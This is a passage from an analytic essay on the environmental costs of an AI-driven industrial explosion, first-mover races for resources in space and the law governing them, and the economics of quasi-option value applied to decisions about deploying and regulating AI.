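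Mines cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, less than 0.1% of the world's land. If their area grew in proportion to the economy, an economy a hundred times larger would have about 10 million square kilometres of mines, still far less land than people use for farming. But mines also do damage well beyond their boundaries, through roads, new settlements and polluted rivers. *Mining drives extensive deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Laura Sonter and colleagues, 2017) found that mining increased forest loss up to 70 kilometres from the mines. *Global threats of extractive industries to vertebrate biodiversity* (Ieuan Lamb and colleagues, 2024) found that mining, quarrying and drilling put 4,642 vertebrate species at risk.

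Poorer ore would make the area per tonne much larger. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that their ocean of solar panels would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, about four times the total in the deposits Flanagan counts. They argue that better mining technology could supply it, because the Earth's crust contains 132 trillion tonnes. But ordinary rock is only about 0.006% copper, so miners would have to process more than 300 trillion tonnes of rock, enough to cover all the land on Earth to a depth of about 80 centimetres. Builders would surely use less copper or switch to aluminium first. Still, the argument that minerals won't run out because ordinary rock contains them is incomplete without an explanation of where the waste would go.

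An automated economy might also help other species. Farming is the largest cause of habitat loss, and robots don't eat, so adding more of them would require no extra farmland. If AI raised crop yields or made animal-free meat cheap, people could return large areas to the wild. Forests would be less likely to grow back where the land was valuable for building.

### What AI uses today

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, a rise of 17%. The 2024 figure was about 1.5% of the world's electricity. That percentage covers all data centres, including those that handle email, banking and video, though *The Kelvin Limit* gives it as AI's share. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity. Reaching that from the 2025 level would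 take growth of about 14% a year.

The IEA put the carbon dioxide from generating this electricity at about 180 million tonnes a year, or 0.5% of what the world emits by burning fuel. It also estimated that data centres use about 560 billion litres of water a year, including water used to generate their electricity, and that this could rise to 1,200 billion by 2030. The water people take from rivers, lakes and aquifers each year is about 7,000 times what data centres use now.

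Local burdens can be large even when the global total is tiny. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and a town in a dry region can reasonably object to a new one. The heat from data centres' electricity use worldwide is negligible for the planet as a whole. Used over a year, 485 terawatt-hours averages 55 gigawatts, which adds about 0.0001 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That would have to grow 36,000-fold to match the heating effect of doubling carbon dioxide.

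The claim that AI data centres are already ruining the planet is therefore exaggerated. But their small share does not show that an industrial explosion would do little damage, because most of the damage in that scenario would come from factories, mines and power plants that robots have not yet built. We can learn more from the current figures about which energy sources people choose when they are in a hurry. According to the IEA, coal and gas supplied more than half of data centres' electricity, even though several of the companies building them had promised to run on clean power.

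### Cleaning up, regulating or leaving

Richer societies often reduce their pollution. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, have fallen by more than 90% since 1980, while the economy has more than tripled. Richer societies can afford filters and new power plants, and people with enough to eat tend to care more about clean air. Judging by the calculations on carbon removal, an automated economy could go much further.

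This record is encouraging about harms that fade once the source stops, but it is less relevant to extinction, which later generations cannot reverse however rich they are. Americans took decades to get rid of most of their sulphur pollution, while an economy that doubled every 1.2 to 2.2 years would grow to between 23 and 320 times its original size in a decade. A society that waited until it was rich to clean up might be able to afford the cleanup, as it expected, but lose much of what it wanted to save in the meantime.

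No filter can catch waste heat, but people could offset it by reflecting sunlight, perhaps with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. Balancing a hundredfold increase in waste heat would mean reducing the sunlight that the Earth absorbs by about 1.6%. One of the main worries about using particles to offset warming from carbon dioxide is that, if the programme stopped, they would disappear within a couple of years while the carbon dioxide stayed, and temperatures would shoot up. Heat from machines doesn't carry the same danger, because a collapse that ended the programme would probably switch off the machines as well. The particles could still change rainfall, and countries would have to agree on who controlled them.

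Moving industry off the Earth would be a more complete solution. The machines could then use far more sunlight and radiate their heat directly into space. The factories themselves would have to move, because power sent down from solar panels in orbit would still become heat on the ground. They would have to move within roughly the 12 to 16 years before waste heat became serious. An economy growing this fast might manage that, but nobody has yet built even a steelworks in space.

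Regulation is the most practical of these answers. Governments already know how to ban coal plants, protect forests and tax emissions, but competition makes regulation difficult. Binder argues that if one American state restricted the robots, the factories would move to a neighbouring state, and that if the United States gave up the robots, China could soon have a far larger industrial base. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that authoritarian countries may be more willing to ignore environmental rules, so an industrial explosion could shift power towards them.

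Binder's growth rates show how much a country might lose by avoiding fossil fuels. Suppose two countries start level and reinvest everything, and one burns fossil fuels at today's costs while the other uses solar power and batteries at the costs projected for 2030. Ignoring construction delays, the first grows at a rate of 0.79 a year and the second at 0.45, so their economies double about every 10.5 and 18.5 months. After five years, the first would be about 52 times its original size and the second about 9.5 times, a gap of more than five to one. The gap falls to about two to one if oil and gas become five times as expensive, which might happen as cheap deposits run out. Even then, most governments would hesitate to let a rival grow to twice their size.

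A treaty would also need nearly every country to take part. A country that now uses 1% of the world's energy could produce the whole hundredfold increase by itself after about 13 doublings, or 16 to 29 years, and every other country would share the resulting warming. Satellites can detect large power plants and cleared forests, so violations would be much harder to hide than research on AI software. Other countries would have to act early, though, while their own industries were still large enough for a trade ban or military threat to have any effect.

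## Lasting claims on resources in space

Moving industry into space would keep its waste heat off the Earth, but the first country or company to do it might take permanent control of most of the resources there. Nearly all the matter and energy people could ever use lies beyond the Earth, and nobody owns it yet. Some writers therefore think the largest irreversible loss from rapid AI progress would happen in space. A society that spread to other stars could also copy its moral errors across the universe with no way to undo them, according to the forum post *The most important thing we'll ever do*.

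The argument involves two harms. Whoever arrives first could claim everything and keep it, which is a problem of allocation. Rivals could also waste resources in their hurry to arrive first. An owner could later decide to share a claim, but nobody can recover energy used up in the race.

### Outgrowing everyone else in the Solar System

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare space to the land Russia took between the mid-1500s and 1900, when its territory grew 50-fold, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia is still powerful largely because of that land. Space is uninhabited, so a country that built factories and solar collectors there could come to dominate all the others without attacking them or making them any poorer.

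MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the Earth receives around two-billionths of the Sun's output, which seems to be a mistake for one two-billionth. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts the sunlight that reaches the Earth at $2 \times 10^{17}$ watts and the Sun's total output at $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts. The correction makes their point stronger. Humanity would have to double its energy use about 44 times to use all of the Sun's output. If industry in space doubled every 1.2 to 2.2 years, as in Binder's model of an automated economy on Earth, those 44 doublings would take 53 to 97 years.

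How much an early start is worth depends on the doubling time. Suppose two countries expand at the same rate until they have claimed all the sunlight, and one starts $L$ years before the other. If industry doubles every $d$ years, the leader ends up with a share of

$$\frac{2^{L/d}}{1 + 2^{L/d}}$$

At Binder's doubling times, a one-year lead gives the leader a 58 to 64% share. If machines in space doubled every month, the same lead would give it 99.98%. A short lead therefore becomes overwhelming only if industry grows much faster than Binder calculates, or if the leader holds the others back.

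In Forethought's *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse consider how a leader might shut out its rivals. A "soft" lock-out means taking scarce assets, such as the best orbits or sites on the Moon, and denying them to rivals. A "hard" lock-out means using force, for example by stationing interceptors in orbit to destroy rockets at launch. They think there is about an 85% chance that growth in space would give the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it would make a decisive advantage possible. These are only judgements, but the people making them take the danger seriously and still think a permanent outcome is much less likely than a recoverable one.

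The contest for control might also be decided on Earth before space matters. A reader commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* asks whether settling the Solar System would add anything to the advantage of a country that already had more than half the world's resources. If it wouldn't, rules for space would come too late. Industry in space is also some way off. Parrack and Moorhouse think data centres in orbit are unlikely to reach a meaningful scale before 2030, though cheap launches could eventually make solar power there cheaper than any energy source on Earth.

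The losers of this race wouldn't have to be poor. A thousandth of the Sun's output, divided among eight billion people, would give each of them about 50 terawatts, or two and a half times what all of humanity uses now. The danger is that whoever held the other 99.9% could do as they liked with everyone else, including taking back the thousandth. But the winner would give up very little by sharing, so an agreement to share might be easier to reach than one would expect with so much at stake.

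### Sending probes to other galaxies

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. The first probes would need to carry only enough information and machinery to start building when they arrived, not people. Accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute, or about 14 seconds of its output by the standard formula for kinetic energy.

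Fourteen seconds of the Sun's output is as much energy as humanity now uses in nearly nine million years, so only a society that already had a large industry in space could launch on this scale. The estimate also leaves out the cost of stopping. A rocket that has to brake from speed $v$ needs a starting mass of

$$\frac{m_{\text{start}}}{m_{\text{end}}} = \left(\frac{1 + v/c}{1 - v/c}\right)^{c/2u}$$

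where $c$ is the speed of light and $u$ is the speed of the exhaust. Fusion might produce exhaust at about a tenth of the speed of light. Braking from 99% of light speed would then take around 300 billion kilograms of fuel for each kilogram that arrived, which is hopeless. From half the speed of light it would take 242 kilograms. Launching 10 billion probes with that much fuel would use about a minute and a half of the Sun's output, so energy is still not the obstacle. But at half the speed of light they could reach only an eighth as many galaxies. Ord points out that the expansion of space would also slow a probe down for free, although relying on this could halve the distance it reached.

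Building the machine itself is much harder. It would have to survive for millions of years between galaxies, land on bare rock and build everything it needs to copy itself. Binder's self-copying economy, by contrast, has 398 industries and can draw on suppliers across a planet. Seeds show that something small can grow and reproduce, but they need soil, water and air. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson judged that settling space was technically feasible but well beyond present abilities, which is still a fair summary. Superintelligent AI might close the gap, but nobody has a good way to estimate how long that would take.

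MacAskill and Moorhouse add that star systems seem easier to defend than to attack. If they are right, the first settlers could hold what they took, and the original division of the stars would last indefinitely.

Settlers could plausibly keep a star system, but it is less plausible that they could keep everything in it safe, partly because attackers would need few resources to launch probes at them. A one-kilogram object moving at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. Defenders ten light years away would have about five weeks between seeing the launch and being hit. They could protect themselves by spreading out over millions of small habitats, and an attacker who wanted to take the system would have to slow down and land among them.

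*First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* (McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas) describes a perception among military planners that attackers have the advantage in space near Earth. If attackers also had the advantage between the stars, the first claims there would be less permanent, but people would probably fight over them.

### Why a race might burn what it is for

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) gives the main argument about waste. Hanson, an economist, wanted to know what a region of space would look like after settlers had passed through it, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In his model, settlers send out "seeds" that land at "oases" such as stars, gather resources and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it.

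The expected number of seeds that one colony delivers to the next stop is

$$G = \frac{R(s)}{C(v,h)\,A(x,v,h)}$$

$R(s)$ is the amount of resources the colony has gathered after a stay of $s$ years, minus the fixed amount needed for a launch site. $C$ is the amount needed for each seed, which depends on the seed's speed $v$ and its hardness $h$ (how well it withstands dust and radiation). $A$ is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive a journey of length $x$. At the front of the expansion every oasis is empty, so a line of settlers keeps going as long as $G$ is at least 1.

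Suppose that $G$ is well above 1 for the settlers in front. Some of them could leave a little earlier, with fewer resources, and still have enough surviving seeds to keep going. They would reach the next oases first and take them, and their descendants would be the new front. This continues until $G$ falls to 1, when each colony puts all it has into launching seeds and on average only one survives. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because settlers with other priorities arrive later.

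Differences in patience can greatly affect how much space settlers reach. If stars are ten light years apart and seeds travel at a tenth of the speed of light, each journey takes a century. Settlers who stay 1,000 years before launching advance ten light years every 1,100 years, while those who stay 100 years advance the same distance every 200. The less patient settlers spread 5.5 times as fast, and in open space they would reach a volume about 166 times as large in the same time.

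Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers in a hurry would leave behind resources that take a long time to exploit, which might include most of a star's light and mass. Slower settlers could use these later, so the waste would be smaller than his title suggests. Hanson says that leaving out these slower settlers may be the most serious gap in his analysis.

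The model also requires many generations of short hops, because selection takes time. Anders Sandberg notes in *Space races* (2018) that settlers who launched directly at distant galaxies would go through only a few generations, so selection pressure might lead to different strategies. The speed of light also limits what a racer can gain. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy and saves about a month on a ten-light-year trip. A month could decide who gets a star, so rivals might spend the extra energy. But Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor acknowledge in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* that it is unclear whether rivals could harvest and burn most of a star's energy this way.

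Hanson's argument is convincing about the direction in which unregulated competition would push settlers, but it can't be used to estimate how much they would waste. Hanson (2008) adds in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Coordination takes time, so it matters how much of the universe people would lose while negotiating.

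### How much is lost by waiting

The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Ord calculates that a signal sent now at the speed of light could eventually reach anything currently within 16.5 billion light years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, twice the number MacAskill and Moorhouse give, though astronomers' counts are uncertain.

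The region loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year. In absolute terms, that is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. As a proportion it is tiny, even for very long delays:

| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still in reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
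| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only about 55 galaxies |

Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers, "Not really." Waiting a century would lose one part in 50 million of the resources we could reach in space, so it would be worth it if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than 0.000002 percentage points. Bostrom starts from the same absolute losses and argues that every second of delay wastes an astronomical number of possible lives, but Ord thinks the proportion lost is what matters for most purposes.

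These figures describe what humanity would lose if everyone waited, but a country that waited alone might lose everything to a rival that didn't. The reason to hurry is therefore competition, which an agreement could remove.

The calculation also assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. In 2025, the team for the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a sky survey in Arizona, reported hints that dark energy is weakening. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there might be no limit to how many galaxies people could reach, and even less reason to rush. If dark energy grew stronger instead, it could tear galaxies apart and leave much less time.

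### What space law allows

All the major space powers are parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II bars countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. But the treaty also lets countries build stations and gives them jurisdiction over their own equipment and crews, so a country can run a base in a crater indefinitely without owning the crater. The treaty's ban on weapons in orbit covers only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so it doesn't prohibit the interceptors in a hard lock-out. Using them to keep others out would still violate the treaty's guarantee of free access.

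The treaty does not specify who owns material that someone has dug up. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have made such resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2015, the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell whatever they extract in space, while disclaiming sovereignty over the places it comes from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws.

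The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, also state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. More than 50 countries have now signed the Accords and agreed to respect "safety zones" around one another's operations. The Accords are not legally binding, and China and Russia have not signed them.

On this reading of the law, a company could mine an entire asteroid and own everything it removed, even though it could never own the asteroid itself. Sunlight is even less protected, because a country could surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would be its own satellites, without claiming a celestial body.

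Gleason warns in *Law in the Final Frontier* that ambiguities like these threaten the peaceful exploration of space. According to Daily Journal's *Space Race 2.0*, governments are also competing to settle what the treaty's terms mean before equipment is in place and practice becomes custom. Almost nobody is extracting resources yet, so this decade may matter more for setting the rules than for extraction itself.

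### Whether rules made now would hold

A country can leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving one year's notice. At Binder's growth rates, the country's industry would less than double by then, but if machines in space doubled every month, its industry would grow 4,096-fold. Countries that never agreed to a treaty may also ignore it once they are strong enough. Spain and Portugal divided the lands beyond Europe between them in 1494, but England, France and the Netherlands took large parts of those lands once they had the ships.

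MacAskill and Moorhouse have a more modest hope for a treaty. If international law clearly prohibited grabbing resources for exclusive use, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. A violation would alert them, but this would help only if somebody responded in time. That is a realistic aim for the Solar System, where countries can watch one another.

Policing would not work between the stars. In a 1998 email discussion of his model, Hanson explained that the cost of catching settlers who slip ahead grows roughly exponentially with the size of their lead. Like published model weights, a launched probe cannot be recalled. In an example from Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, police who arrived three weeks after a robbery would be useless. Help from a neighbouring galaxy might take millions of years.

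Any enforcement would therefore have to travel with the settlers. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed in July 2026 to slow the development of superintelligence so that it arrives in 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. A supplement to the plan suggests that every probe could carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stop the new colony from seizing what belongs to others. Delaney and Taylor develop the idea:

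1. Countries agree on a short code that prohibits wasteful racing, astronomical cruelty and anything that could destroy the universe.
2. Every probe leaves the Solar System with a nightwatchman that enforces the code.
3. The nightwatchman stays more powerful than anyone in the colony, but otherwise lets people govern themselves.
4. No probe leaves the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman on board.

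The third prohibition exists because of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Even star systems secure against invasion would have no defence against it. Binder puts the chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately at about 25%.

Delaney and Taylor admit that their proposal is a form of lock-in. A bad code could block moral progress everywhere, and a fault shared by identical nightwatchmen could endanger every colony at once. Even the short code would be hard to write. A reader's comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the supplement as saying that advanced AI might have to work out the exact limits of some prohibitions. Delaney and Taylor would probably oppose their own plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. No one can guarantee that about any AI system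 today, so the proposal is a better argument for delaying launches than for building nightwatchmen.

A simpler option would be to ban interstellar probes until countries agree on rules. By Ord's figures, almost nothing would be lost even if negotiations took centuries. The ban would also be fairly easy to monitor at first, because launching one probe that could brake at its destination, at half the speed of light, would take as much energy as humanity now uses in two days. But launches would get easier to hide as industry in space grew, and a single self-copying probe that escaped could defeat the ban.

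### Whether such distant stakes should count today

The number of reachable galaxies is so large that it can outweigh every other consideration. But like Bostrom's count of future lives, it matters little to people who discount the distant future. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) notes that Bostrom's case for settling space quickly also assumes impartial utilitarianism. Even people who accept the moral case need a reason to think that a decision made now would still affect who holds a distant galaxy billions of years later. A treaty that any party can leave in a year gives them only a weak reason.

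Even governments with no interest in other galaxies would have good reason to agree on rules for sharing sunlight, orbits and the Moon while no country is far enough ahead to refuse. If industry in space grew as fast as an automated economy might on Earth, one country could gain a dangerous amount of power over people alive today.

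## Calculating the value of keeping an option open

Banning interstellar probes for a century would sacrifice almost nothing, but most delays sacrifice more. A government that holds back a useful technology for a year gives up a year of its benefits, so it has to ask whether it could learn enough in that year to make up for the loss.

Economists worked out how to answer this in two 1974 papers about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began with Allen Kneese's complaint that the pollution studies he had reviewed treated uncertain damage as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, looked at plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners choose the irreversible option too often if they replace each uncertain benefit with its average and compare the totals, as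 if everything had to be settled at once. This is true even of planners who are not averse to risk. As with Arrow and Fisher's redwoods, only planners who wait can act on what they learn later.

### The model in symbols

The simplest version has two periods. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the decision maker goes ahead in the first period and 0 if they wait, and let $x_2$ be the same for the second period. Going ahead is irreversible, so if $x_1 = 1$, then $x_2 = 1$. The value from the first period is $u_1(x_1)$ and the value from the second is $u_2(x_1, x_2, \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for whatever the decision maker doesn't yet know, such as whether a technology is safe. The decision maker learns $\theta$ between the two periods.

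Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, uses this model to compare several expected values, three of which are enough to define quasi-option value. With $E$ for the average over everything $\theta$ might turn out to be, they are

$$V_{\text{now}} = u_1(1) + E\left[u_2(1,1,\theta)\right]$$

$$V_{\text{learn}} = u_1(0) + E\left[\max_{x_2} u_2(0,x_2,\theta)\right]$$

$$V_{\text{blind}} = u_1(0) + \max_{x_2} E\left[u_2(0,x_2,\theta)\right]$$

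People who wait and learn can pick the best action for each possible truth. People who wait without learning have to pick one action and live with it whatever the truth is. Quasi-option value is the difference between the two:

$$QOV = V_{\text{learn}} - V_{\text{blind}}$$

Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has waited. It is never negative, because anyone who learns the truth can still do what they would have done without it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that "quasi" was added because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity, which depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative.

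### A worked example

Suppose a government can deploy a technology now or wait one period. Deploying it now earns 10 in the first period. In the second period the technology earns 50 if it is safe (probability 0.8) and loses 150 if it is harmful (probability 0.2). Nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Waiting earns nothing in the first period, but by the second the government knows whether the technology is safe.

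$$V_{\text{now}} = 10 + 0.8 \times 50 - 0.2 \times 150 = 20$$

$$V_{\text{learn}} = 0 + 0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 0 = 40$$

$$V_{\text{blind}} = 0 + \max(0,\ 0.8 \times 50 - 0.2 \times 150) = 10$$

An official who compares deploying now with never deploying compares 20 with 0 and goes ahead. An official who also considers deploying later, but forgets that the government will know more by then, compares 20 with 10 and still goes ahead. Both are wrong, because waiting is worth 40 when that knowledge is counted. The quasi-option value is $40 - 10 = 30$, and waiting is worth 20 more than deploying now.

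The 30 comes entirely from the harmful case. A government that learned nothing would still deploy in the second period because the odds favour it, so learning changes its decision only if the technology is harmful. That change saves 150 with a probability of 0.2, an expected saving of 30.

The 50 that a safe technology earns doesn't affect the choice, because the government collects it either way. Deploying now gains 10 and adds an expected loss of 30, which would still be a bad trade if the 50 were 500. Describing how good the technology will eventually be is therefore a weaker argument for rapid deployment than it seems. Advocates need to show that delay would lose some of the benefit. It often would, since some patients would die waiting for a cure, and a more valuable technology usually earns more in its first period too.

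The next table varies the chance of harm and leaves everything else the same.

| Chance of harm | Deploy now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 40 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 40 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 25% | 10 | 37.5 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 40% | −20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The official who compares deploying now with never deploying would deploy at any chance of harm below 30%. Counting what the government could learn by waiting lowers that limit to about 6.7%. Learning is worth most when the chance of harm is 25%, where a government that had to decide without it would have no reason to prefer either choice.

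Suppose the government could withdraw the technology for free as soon as it proved harmful, before it did any damage. Deploying now would then be worth $10 + 0.8 \times 50 = 50$, which is 10 more than waiting. The best choice changes even though the technology is just as likely to be harmful as before. Deploying now would still be better if withdrawal cost less than 50. At a cost of exactly 50, the two choices would be equally good, because the 0.2 chance of having to withdraw would reduce the expected value of deploying by 10.

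Few real choices are all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that some of the results need modifying when people can choose how much to develop. Suppose that deploying to a tenth of users earned 5 in the first period, because the government could start with the people who needed the technology most, and that any harm was a tenth as large. That would be worth $5 + 40 - 3 = 42$, slightly better than waiting. But a small start would be much less attractive if the harm could spread by itself, as a virus does, because the harm wouldn't shrink in proportion to the number of users.

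### Why a profitable investment may have to wait

Companies face the same problem when they spend money they can't get back. The usual rule is to go ahead with a project if its net present value is above zero, that is, if the expected income, discounted to today, exceeds the cost. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, explains why this rule is often wrong. A company that could build a factory holds something like a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the project has to earn enough to cover the option's value as well as the construction cost.

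Fisher sets out their example of a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose the factory costs $800 to build, widgets sell for $100, and the discount rate is 10%. Next year the price will either rise or fall by 50%, with equal probability, and then stay at that level. The average of the two possible prices is $100, so this year's widget brings in $100 and all later widgets have an expected present value of $1,000. Subtracting the $800 cost gives a net present value of $300 for building today.

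If the company waits a year and the price rises to $150, the factory will be worth $1,650 and bring a profit of $850, or $773 in today's money. If the price falls to $50, the factory will be worth $550 and the company won't build it. Waiting is therefore worth half of $773, or about $386. The company should wait even though the project is profitable today.

The bar rises with volatility, even though the average price stays the same:

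| Possible rise or fall in price | Net present value needed to build now |
|---|---|
| None | Anything above 0 |
| 20% | $160 |
| 50% | $571 |
| 80% | $1,600 |

Larger swings make waiting more valuable. They increase both the possible gain and the possible loss, but a company that waits can build only if the news is good. With swings of 80%, the factory has to be worth three times what it costs before building at once makes sense.

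The more heavily a decision maker discounts the future, the weaker the case for waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Going ahead now has an expected value of 1. Waiting to learn the payoff is worth 1.5 before discounting, so waiting is better unless the decision maker values next period's money at less than two thirds of today's. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already stated the general rule for companies, that they should invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

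Some companies seem to account for the value of keeping an option open when they invest. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examined when Canadian copper mines added capacity and how much they added. The data fitted option theory well and were inconsistent with the simple rule of investing whenever net present value is positive. But mine owners can use a long record of copper prices to estimate how far the price might move. Nobody has a comparable record for the dangers of advanced AI, so the theory is more useful there for deciding which questions to ask than for calculating an exact number.

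### Counting the same gain twice

Dixit and Pindyck define option value differently from Arrow and Fisher. They take the best result available to someone who can act now or later, and subtract the best result available to someone who must act now or never. For the government in the worked example, this gives $40 - 20 = 20$, whereas Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is 30.

Traeger shows that the two definitions are not equivalent, contrary to Fisher's argument. Fisher's proof cancels the first-period payoffs from both sides, which is valid only if waiting would be the better choice even without learning. In the example, waiting would be worse without learning (10 versus 20), and the two option values differ by exactly that gap.

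The quasi-option value of 30 is the charge that would correct an official who forgets about learning. Subtracting it from the 20 for deploying now leaves −10, against 10 for waiting, so the official would see that waiting is better by 20. The government should pay at most 20 to be able to wait and learn, because waiting and learning yields 40 and deploying at once yields 20. If it spent 25 on a testing programme because the quasi-option value was 30, it would end up with $40 - 25 = 15$, which is less than the 20 from deploying at once.

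The easiest way to count the gain twice is to add the 30 to the 40 for waiting, which already includes everything the government would learn. Another is to subtract the 30 from the value of deployment as well as including it in the value of waiting, which would widen the gap between them from 20 to 50. Reiling and Anderson's *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* describes how economists debated whether to count the older kind of option value as a cost of development, in disputes such as the one over a dam in Hells Canyon. An analyst can count an option value as a cost of development or as a benefit of preservation, but not both.

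People can also leave something out. If the technology earned 25 in the first period instead of 10, deploying now would be worth 35, which is more than the quasi-option value of 30. But waiting would still be worth 40. The missing 10 is what Traeger calls the simple option value, the value of being able to deploy later even without learning anything. The correct rule is to go ahead now only if

$$NPV > QOV + SOV$$

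where $NPV$ is the value of acting now compared with never acting and $SOV$ is the simple option value.

Option value is part of expected value, not an alternative to it. The 40 for waiting, for example, is an expected value. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that AI systems designed to maximise expected value will commit themselves to irreversible actions too early. This is a fair criticism of a system that treats each decision as its last, but a system that included its later choices in the calculation would wait when it should.

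### The argument on both sides of AI policy

Supporters and opponents of new AI laws both argue from the value of keeping options open. They reach different conclusions partly because they have different options in mind, such as a government's freedom to regulate, a state's ability to survive a crisis, or a company's freedom to build. In each case it helps to ask which choice would be harder to undo.

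The broadest version comes from the Institute for Law & AI. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well. Their argument has four assumptions:

1. AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to handle it.
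3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The fourth assumption connects their argument to the two-period model. A government gains nothing from learning that a technology is harmful if it can't act on the knowledge in time. Winter and Bullock therefore want companies to report on their most capable models, auditors to check those reports, employees to be free to warn of dangers, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. Most of this would be easy to reverse. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

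Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on such measures. Even perfect information is worth only what it lets people gain or avoid, which in the worked example is 20. They reply, in effect, that the stakes are so enormous that a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost a thousand times over. But that depends on how much a measure would help, and their conclusion requires only "some positive impact", which could be too small to justify the spending.

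Winter and Bullock are more convincing about a 2025 proposal to stop American states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, which the Senate removed from a bill 99 to 1. They argue that Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, would probably not have reversed the ban or soon replaced the state laws with federal ones. The ban would therefore have given up the option of enforcing state laws and gained nothing in return.

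The same statistic counts against Winter and Bullock's advice to hold off on stricter rules, because a Congress that passes so few laws may not be able to act when it needs to. Suppose the government in the worked example might be unable to use what it learns, and would then end up with nothing. Waiting is worth 40 times the chance that it can use what it learns, so waiting beats deploying now only if that chance is above one half. Winter and Bullock would answer that Congress should give agencies flexible powers in advance. Their example is a Californian bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the threshold much faster than the legislature.

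A regulator that keeps the power to change its rules makes the future less predictable for a company deciding whether to build a data centre, so the company may wait too. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) notes that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, so governments that want more of it need stable and credible policies. A published schedule for reviewing the rules would reduce companies' uncertainty without fixing the rules forever.

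Frelinger and Mueller (2026), of the think tank RAND, are more concerned with war in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They worry that states will race towards artificial general intelligence because each expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, but would not try to restrict the pace of progress. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, likewise makes resilience central to national strategy.

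Resilience keeps options open by making disasters smaller, and a country can usually cut back a resilience programme if it proves unnecessary. But this strategy lets deployment of the technology, which is harder to undo, go ahead at full speed. In the worked example, deploying now beats waiting only if resilience reduces the loss from 150 to below 50. Resilience might do that for a cyberattack on power stations, but it would do much less for a permanent loss of control over AI. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, another RAND paper, argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies are permissible, rather than simply be weighed against other considerations.

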